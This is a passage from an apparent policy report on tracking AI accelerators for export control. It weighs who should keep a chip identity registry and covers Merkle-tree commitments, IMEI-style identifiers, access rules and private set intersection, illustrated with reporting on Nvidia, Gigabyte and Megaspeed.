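Medical researchers have measured typing errors more closely. *Error Rates of Data Processing Methods in Clinical Research* reviews 93 papers on the subject. *Development of a data collection and management system in West Africa* reports that staff at four research sites initially made errors in 0.02 to 2.12 percent of data fields. If clerks typed a serial number and a fingerprint for each chip at those rates, 0.04 to 4.2 percent of entries would contain an error. The assumed 0.5 percent is well within that range.

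The West African project had staff enter everything twice, and a supervisor corrected each difference, which brought the recorded error rate to zero. An error that both typists made would have gone unnoticed. A chip registry could avoid most typing by accepting only files from the manufacturer or from the operator's software.

Clearing typing errors automatically would also help. If it removed nine out of ten false flags in the one-in-1,000 case, about 500 would remain alongside the 950 real ones, so roughly two in three flags would be real. However, IAPS warns that some bad data would be deliberate. If BIS never inspected anyone, exporters and resellers would have little reason to report sales correctly beyond respect for the law.

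Investigators can also look at how the flags cluster. If 0.5 percent of entries contain clerical errors, most filings of 64 chips would have none, and independent errors would practically never affect 20 entries in one filing. Twenty flags in one filing therefore almost certainly have a common cause. The chips could have been diverted, but someone could also have shifted a spreadsheet column down by one row, so investigators should ask for the original file before accusing the buyer.

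### What a full match leaves unproven

A full match establishes that a chip with the filed key answered the check, that the chip is on the recorded board, and that the registry lists the filer as its owner. The filer may still be a shell company, and no measurement of the hardware can reveal its beneficial owner, the person or company that ultimately owns or controls it.

Avellar and Grunewald propose that exporters collect the names of the buyer's parent companies, beneficial owners and major shareholders for high-risk sales, and screen them against US restriction lists. Commercial software can do much of the screening, but it will miss an owner whose links to the buyer are not in its data. Because the screening happens before the sale, it also misses later takeovers.

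When machines are leased, one company owns them and another controls them. IAPS gives the example of Microsoft, which in 2023 housed, and probably owned, thousands of Nvidia chips that only OpenAI used. IAPS therefore recommends that exporters visit both the building that houses the chips and the offices of the company that owns or has exclusive use of them. A registry could add fields for the site operator and the main tenant, but its staff would have to check the entries against contracts.

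The match is even less informative about who uses a chip day to day. Schneider and colleagues noted in 2023 that iFlyTek, a Chinese company on a US blacklist, was renting controlled Nvidia chips through the cloud, which was legal at the time. Each of those chips could have been a full match. An H100 can also serve seven customers at once, so a single "user" field would often be wrong.

Evidence of use has to come from the cloud provider's own records. Avellar and Grunewald propose audits that estimate how much computing each customer received:

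operations = peak operations per second × utilization × active seconds × number of accelerators

A customer that rented 64 H100s for 30 days and ran them at 40 percent utilization would have performed about 6.6 × 10²² operations. An auditor would take the hours from billing records and logs that show which machines each customer had. Attestation can confirm that the provider has the 64 chips, but not that the logs name the right customer. A customer could also stay below a reporting threshold by dividing its work among several providers, so Avellar and Grunewald suggest that providers share information about their customers, as banks do to detect fraud.

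## Who keeps the authoritative identity database

The matching program looks up every fingerprint in an identity database, so anyone who can edit the database can change the program's results. In the 64-chip case, the program classes the 20 chips that the buyer sold abroad as "not seen". If an accomplice deleted those chips' entries, the program would class them as "absent key" instead, and an official might mistake them for typing errors.

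Nobody appears to keep an authoritative identity database for AI accelerators yet. Much of the information exists, but in separate records that each company keeps for its own purposes.

### Who can answer which question

NVIDIA can answer some questions alone because it certifies its own devices. The foundry, server makers and regulators can each answer some alone too. Answering others requires a join, which means matching two lists by an identifier that appears in both.

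| Question | Who can answer it alone | Records to join if nobody can |
|---|---|---|
| Did the foundry make this die? | Foundry | |
| Does this key belong to a genuine chip? | Chip designer | |
| Who bought the chip first? | Chip designer | |
| Which machine contains this board, and who bought the machine? | Server maker | |
| Which company says it owns the chip now? | Regulator, if filings cite the chip | |
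| Did every good die become an enrolled chip? | Nobody | The foundry's production list and the designer's enrolment records |
| Who owns the chips in a seized server? | Nobody | The server maker's parts list and the regulator's filings |
| Have companies in two countries claimed the same chip? | Nobody | Both countries' filings |

In November 2026, matching serial numbers to a manufacturer's records showed where some smuggled chips may have come from. According to The Straits Times' *Taiwan’s Gigabyte traces AI servers reportedly found in China to Malaysian customer*, Bloomberg had found serial numbers in Chinese documents for a system with 72 Nvidia Blackwell chips, reportedly installed in Shanghai. Gigabyte, the Taiwanese company that built the system, compared the numbers with its shipping records and found that it had sent the equipment to a customer in Malaysia in late 2025.

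Bloomberg's documents placed the servers in China, and Gigabyte's records trace them only as far as a Malaysian customer, which Gigabyte did not name. *Gigabyte Says Malaysian Customer Received NVIDIA Servers Found In China* notes that the serial numbers came from financial documents and that Bloomberg did not establish that Megaspeed had diverted the hardware. A borrower might list machines it doesn't have to raise money, so the documents are weaker evidence than signed answers from the 72 GPUs would be.

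Gigabyte also said that neither US officials nor Taiwanese investigators had contacted it. The records were linked because journalists obtained the documents and Gigabyte chose to answer. A registry could make such linking routine for an official who has a serial number, but someone would still have to get the number out of China.

### The manufacturer

Nvidia could start a database of its own chips sooner than anyone else, because it already certifies their keys. It can also pressure customers without a new law. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* reports that cloud providers in the region must join Fleet Intelligence, Nvidia's monitoring service, to become official partners. Partners get preferred access to chips, which gives providers a strong reason to join.

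But Nvidia earns its revenue from the companies it would be checking. If the database revealed large-scale diversion, Nvidia would lose customers and the case for tighter export controls would be stronger. Anthropic, an AI company that buys Nvidia's hardware, gave accounts of chip smuggling that Nvidia dismissed in 2025 as "tall tales". TechSpot's *Jensen Huang finally admits Nvidia chips were smuggled into China* (2026) describes the Nvidia chief executive's later admission under oath as a reversal of his earlier position.

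Nvidia's statements about tracking have changed too. In May 2025, Reuters reported that the company had said it could not track its products after selling them. On 29 October 2026, Huang said of Megaspeed's GPUs that Nvidia had "counted every one", according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang says ties to company under spying probe*. Both statements could be true, because Nvidia can send staff to count a customer's chips without knowing where they will be a week later.

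The count of Megaspeed's chips is disputed. Grunewald (2026), in *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*, writes that Nvidia audited Megaspeed in late 2025 at the US government's request and failed to find about 50,000 of the 136,000 chips. Nvidia later said that visits to more warehouses had let it identify "substantially" all of them, but it didn't say how many chips were at those warehouses. Two of the eight data center operators that Nvidia said it had visited told Bloomberg they had no Megaspeed hardware.

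Stanciuc (2026), in *Megaspeed imported $787m of Nvidia chips after the 2025 ban*, describes the gap differently. In her account of Bloomberg's reporting, Nvidia gave US officials a count of the chips its hardware partners had sold to Megaspeed, and it was 50,000 too low. For a registry keeper, an undercount would be more worrying than losing track of known chips. If Nvidia knew about all 136,000 chips and couldn't find some, it could at least list the missing ones, but if its sales records omitted 50,000, inspectors working from those records would never have looked for them.

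Nvidia says the allegations against Megaspeed "were thoroughly investigated and debunked last year", according to Asianet Newsable's *Jensen Huang Says Nvidia Counted All GPUs At Firm Under Probe*. Megaspeed denies smuggling. The US Justice Department is leading a criminal investigation, Evertiq's *US confirms criminal export control investigation into Megaspeed* (2026) reports. Nvidia could support its claim by giving investigators the fingerprint of each chip it counted and a response signed by that chip.

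A manufacturer also loses track of chips when other companies resell them. Nvidia says it stopped all sales and shipments to Megaspeed in June 2025. Stanciuc cites Malaysian trade records showing that Megaspeed imported at least 17,544 GB300 chips that November. Server makers or resellers may have supplied them, in which case Nvidia's list of direct buyers would name those companies instead of Megaspeed.

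China objects to American control of tracking. On 31 July 2025, its internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain possible "backdoors" in the H20, a chip Nvidia designed to comply with US limits on sales to China. The regulator cited American lawmakers' calls for tracking functions in exported chips. Nvidia replied that its chips had no backdoors that would let anyone access or control them remotely.

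An identity database doesn't need the chips to transmit anything, since an owner can collect the proofs and submit them. Still, Chinese officials could reasonably ask what else an American company would do with a list of every data center that has its chips. They also have an industrial motive for distrusting Nvidia, because Beijing has limited imports of Nvidia chips to help Chinese chipmakers.

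### The foundry

TSMC sees almost every advanced accelerator before its designer can sell it, and it doesn't compete with chip designers or choose their customers. It would therefore be a good source for the list of chips that exist. But it knows much less about what happens to chips after they leave TSMC, and it wouldn't have a record of who owned a chip after two resales. Its records also leave out dies from other foundries, including Chinese ones.

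The blogger nacicankaya proposes publishing a hash of TSMC's production list. The hash would be a cryptographic commitment, a short value that fixes the list's contents without revealing them. nacicankaya only infers that TSMC has kept such a list. If TSMC has deleted its older records, it can't commit to them.

Part of the argument for acting early is the risk from insiders. In August 2025, Taiwanese authorities detained three people, including current and former TSMC employees, on suspicion of stealing secrets about its newest manufacturing process. Investigators found more than 1,000 photographs of confidential screens. nacicankaya sees the case as a warning about production records too, although altering a database is harder than photographing a screen.

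A Merkle tree for eight chips starts with a salted hash of each chip's ECID:

h₁ = SHA-256(salt₁ ‖ ECID₁), and so on up to h₈

TSMC then joins neighbouring hashes and hashes each pair, which gives four values:

h₁₂ = SHA-256(h₁ ‖ h₂), h₃₄ = SHA-256(h₃ ‖ h₄), h₅₆ = SHA-256(h₅ ‖ h₆), h₇₈ = SHA-256(h₇ ‖ h₈)

Doing the same to these four gives h₁₂₃₄ and h₅₆₇₈, and hashing those two together gives a single value, the root, which TSMC publishes.

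To prove later that chip 3 was on the list, TSMC discloses the chip's ECID and salt along with three hashes: h₄, h₁₂ and h₅₆₇₈. An inspector calculates h₃ from the ECID and salt, then works up the tree:

h₃₄ = SHA-256(h₃ ‖ h₄)

h₁₂₃₄ = SHA-256(h₁₂ ‖ h₃₄)

root = SHA-256(h₁₂₃₄ ‖ h₅₆₇₈)

If the result equals the published root, chip 3 was on the original list. TSMC can't produce a valid proof for a chip it added later, because it would have to find different inputs that give the same hashes.

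The proof needs one hash for each level of the tree, and each extra level doubles the number of chips the tree can hold. A tree with 23 levels can hold 8,388,608 chips and one with 24 can hold 16,777,216, so a list of 10 million needs 24 levels. The proof for one chip on that list is therefore 24 hashes of 32 bytes, or 768 bytes, plus the chip's ECID and salt. The hashes for the whole list would take up 320 megabytes.

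The salts matter because each proof reveals the hash of a neighbouring chip, which may come from the same wafer and have an easily guessed ECID. The proof's length also reveals roughly how many chips are on the list, since 24 hashes imply between 8.4 million and 16.8 million. TSMC could hide the count by adding random dummy hashes.

TSMC would have to publish a new root whenever it added a batch of chips. Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs for website certificates, uses the same kind of tree and had logged over 2.5 billion certificates by nacicankaya's count. Its logs can prove that a new tree contains everything in the old one, in the same order. TSMC would need this feature, or an insider could remove a chip between one root and the next without being noticed.

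A commitment exposes later changes to the list, but it can't show that the list was complete to begin with. Suppose a lot of 25 wafers contains 1,500 H100 dies, and an employee leaves out one wafer before TSMC calculates the root. The root for the remaining 1,440 dies is still valid, and nobody can detect or recover the missing 60 from it.

Inspectors could look for gaps in the wafer numbers, but the employee might have recorded the missing wafer as broken. Comparing TSMC's list with Nvidia's enrolment records would be a better test, because any chips Nvidia had enrolled from that wafer would contradict TSMC's list. To hide the chips, someone would have to remove them from both companies' records.

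nacicankaya considers a false original list a contrived threat, because somebody would have had to make secret chips before governments had much reason to want them. That is fairly convincing for chips already in use. It is less convincing for future production, since a government that expects a treaty to rely on TSMC's list will know in advance that unlisted chips are valuable.

TSMC may also see little benefit to itself. A root would reveal no trade secrets, but it would confirm that the records exist, and prosecutors and regulators might then demand them.

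### A national regulator

Unlike a private keeper, a regulator can inspect companies' premises, require companies to file and punish those that lie, if the law gives it those powers. An agency such as BIS already receives information about buyers and could join it to a manufacturer's list without requiring the buyer or the manufacturer to trust its competitors.

However, BIS has less authority abroad. It can make a seller report the first foreign buyer, but it may struggle to get the company that buys the chips three sales later to correct the record. Other governments may not want their data centers' holdings in an American database, especially if military contractors own some of the chips. If every country kept its own list, a company could register the same chip in two countries without either regulator noticing.

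Regulators also come under pressure from the companies they oversee. According to Stanciuc, Nvidia's general counsel called the Commerce Department official in charge of chip export controls in late summer 2025 and asked whether BIS had played a role in Singapore's detention of a Megaspeed executive. Such calls are common, and Stanciuc's account doesn't show that this one changed anything. But an official who can reassign chips in a database should have to record such contacts, and a second official should have to approve any reassignment.

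### An international body

Only an international body could plausibly persuade rival governments to list their chips in one system, including the accelerators China makes for itself. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* proposes that chip manufacturers register their factories with such a body and report how many chips they make and where they send them. Inspectors would check these reports against factory output logs, shipping documents and the purchase records of large cloud companies.

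A registry is practical because few factories can make the most advanced chips. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, fewer than two dozen could make chips in the most advanced size classes (below 14 nanometres) as of 2023, and a registry needs engineering work but no fundamental research. The political work is much harder. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* suggests that the United States, Taiwan, South Korea and Japan help define which chips to register, but China would probably object to a definition written by that group.

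The International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear facilities, is a model for limiting how much control states must give up. Governments keep their own accounts of nuclear material and report to the agency, which checks them. A chip agency could work similarly, with each government keeping a national database and a shared procedure for finding conflicting records. It would still need a treaty, and a government that expelled the inspectors could stop updating its database.

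*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* warns that the power to disable chips remotely would give its holder political leverage that many states would reject. A registry doesn't have to include that power, but its keeper could still make a chip hard to sell by marking its entry as unverified. Member states would therefore want a right of appeal.

### An independent non-profit

A non-profit could start the database with a few manufacturers and cloud companies while governments negotiated a treaty. Because it would not sell chips or set export policy, companies might share information with it that they would not give to Nvidia or a foreign government.

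Its weakness is that smugglers could decline to join. A refundable deposit might help. The manufacturer could pay the non-profit 5 percent of a chip's price, or $1,500 for a $30,000 chip, and the registered owner could collect $300 of it each year for five years. A smuggler might gladly give up the $300 a year, but the unclaimed payments would show that the chip needed attention.

The scheme needs either a law or an agreement among a handful of companies to make manufacturers charge the deposit. If Nvidia and the largest cloud companies paid the staff's salaries, the non-profit would share some of their incentives. The courts of its host country could also order it to hand over the data.

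### Comparing the five keepers

| Keeper | Completeness | Incentive to misreport | Exposure to insiders | Confidentiality | Acceptance abroad |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturer | All its own chips, few later owners | Strong, because diversion is embarrassing and customers bring revenue | High if the same staff control keys and records | Rivals would not share their sales | Poor in China |
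| Foundry | All the dies it makes, few owners | Weaker, though it depends on large customers | High before it publishes a root, lower afterwards | Good if only the root is public | Better than for a US agency, but uncertain in China |
| National regulator | Good at home with a filing law, patchy abroad | Some, if the figures would embarrass the government | High for staff who can reassign chips | Secrecy laws help, but foreign spies have a clear target | Poor among rivals |
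| International body | Potentially every maker and member state | Members may hide their own chips | Staff may answer to their home governments | States would resist listing military sites | Best of the five, if they agree a treaty |
| Independent non-profit | Voluntary members, unless a law requires filing | Low, unless listed companies fund it | High if a small staff has broad access | Depends on its rules and host country | Moderate |

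Several bodies should each keep part of the database. Manufacturers should sign the enrolment records, and foundries should publish commitments to the dies they make. National regulators can keep the owners' names and the transfers, since they are best able to force corrections. An independent non-profit could compare entries between countries until an international body exists to take over.

This division makes fraud harder because no single insider could create a chip, assign it an owner and hide the change. It also creates more points where the process can stall. For example, if the foundry and the chip designer used different names for the same lot, thousands of legitimate chips could fail to match.

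### How the phone industry does it

Mobile phones already have a shared system of identity numbers. The GSMA, the trade association for mobile network operators, oversees the 15-digit IMEI number in every phone. It allocates the first eight digits, which identify the model, through regional bodies. The manufacturer assigns the next six, so one allocation covers a million phones. The last is a check digit, calculated from the others to catch any single mistyped digit.

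The GSMA can therefore tell which model a number belongs to without knowing who bought the phone. Operators report lost and stolen phones to a shared block list, and other participating operators can refuse to connect those phones. Police, insurers and second-hand dealers can also check a phone's status, and some countries offer a public lookup. In general, the operator that blocked a phone has to remove the block.

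An AI chip registry could copy the same division of work, with a central body defining the format, manufacturers issuing the identifiers, and companies with direct knowledge of a chip reporting changes to its status. The registry could also borrow the check digit. Two extra characters calculated from a 64-character fingerprint would catch about 255 of every 256 random copying errors when a clerk enters the fingerprint.

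One weakness of the phone system is that several phones can have the same IMEI. Criminals can rewrite the IMEI on some phones, and careless manufacturers sometimes give many phones the same one. In 2020, police in the Indian city of Meerut reported that more than 13,500 phones shared a single IMEI. Blocking it would have cut off all of them, including any with honest owners. Pakistan's national system can instead pair a duplicated IMEI with particular SIM cards, so existing users keep their service but new copies don't get any.

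An accelerator with a device key avoids most of this trouble, because nobody can sign a nonce with only a copy of its fingerprint. The registry could ask both claimants to sign a nonce and see which one has the chip, though a tenant or a relay could still confuse the result.

The phone system has an advantage that a chip registry would lack, because a phone is of little use without a network, and the network checks its number. An accelerator can train models for years without anyone checking its identity.

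### Who may read, correct and delete

Making the whole database public would help outsiders find smuggling. With a public list of servers and their buyers, Bloomberg could have traced the Shanghai system to Malaysia without waiting for Gigabyte. But the list would also reveal when an AI company was preparing a large training run and help thieves find warehouses full of $30,000 chips.

A registry could answer narrow questions instead. Someone considering buying a used H100 might submit its fingerprint and the seller's name, and learn only whether the seller is the listed owner and whether anyone disputes it. A customs officer could learn a chip's model and whether an owner had reported it missing. Regulators would see full entries for their own country and ask for others case by case. The public could see national totals.

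The type of identifier affects how safe these lookups are. Nobody can guess a 256-bit fingerprint, so a person who submits one has probably seen the chip's certificate or one of its records. Serial numbers may run in sequence, so a competitor could submit a million of them and use the answers to map the market. The registry should limit serial number searches to verified accounts and cap how many each account can make.

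The keeper should log every search, since a corrupt employee could sell information without changing any records. An outside auditor should review the log. Owners should not see it, though this may seem less fair, because it would warn a smuggler that investigators were looking.

The registry should record corrections as new entries and keep the old ones. If a clerk recorded the wrong board for an H100, the owner and the repairer could sign a correction, and an investigator could still see the original mistake. The registry could publish a Merkle root of its entries every day and give each owner the proof for its chips. If an employee later altered an entry, the chip's owner could show that it no longer matched the published root.

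Deletion needs tighter limits, because a smuggler would want a chip's entry deleted. The keeper should retain the entry even after the chip is destroyed. However, privacy laws may require it to remove personal details, such as the name of an employee who signed a transfer. The keeper can put only a salted hash of the name in the permanent record and store the name and salt elsewhere. If it later deletes the name and salt, the record remains intact but no longer identifies the person.

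### Finding duplicates without revealing buyers

Suppose Malaysia and Thailand each keep a registry and don't want to show each other their lists. The buyer in Malaysia still claims the 20 chips it sold abroad, and the new owner has registered them in Thailand. Neither registry would detect the conflict from its own list.

The registries could find it with private set intersection, a way to compare two lists while revealing little beyond the entries they share. Malaysia chooses a secret number a, and Thailand chooses a secret number b. For a fingerprint x in Malaysia and a fingerprint y in Thailand, they proceed as follows:

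1. Malaysia converts x into a suitable mathematical value H(x), raises it to the power a, and sends the result, H(x)ᵃ, to Thailand.
2. Thailand raises that to the power b and returns H(x)ᵃᵇ. It also sends H(y)ᵇ for its own fingerprint.
3. Malaysia raises H(y)ᵇ to the power a, which gives H(y)ᵃᵇ.
4. If H(x)ᵃᵇ equals H(y)ᵃᵇ, the two fingerprints are the same.

The powers give the same result in either order, so matching fingerprints give matching values. Neither country can undo the other's secret power, for much the same reason that nobody can work out a private key from a public one. If Thailand returns the values in the order it received them, Malaysia learns which 20 of its own entries have a match and can then ask Thailand about only those.

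With 10 million entries apiece, each registry would have to calculate 20 million powers. At a tenth of a millisecond each, that would take one processor core about 33 minutes, so the registries could run the comparison every night. Each would learn the length of the other's list, unless they added random entries to disguise the length.

A dishonest registry that obtained Nvidia's list of fingerprints could enter them all into the procedure and learn which chips were in the other country. To prevent this, an auditor could check that each registry enters only fingerprints from signed ownership records. But the auditor would see one country's list at a time, and some governments would still refuse to allow that.
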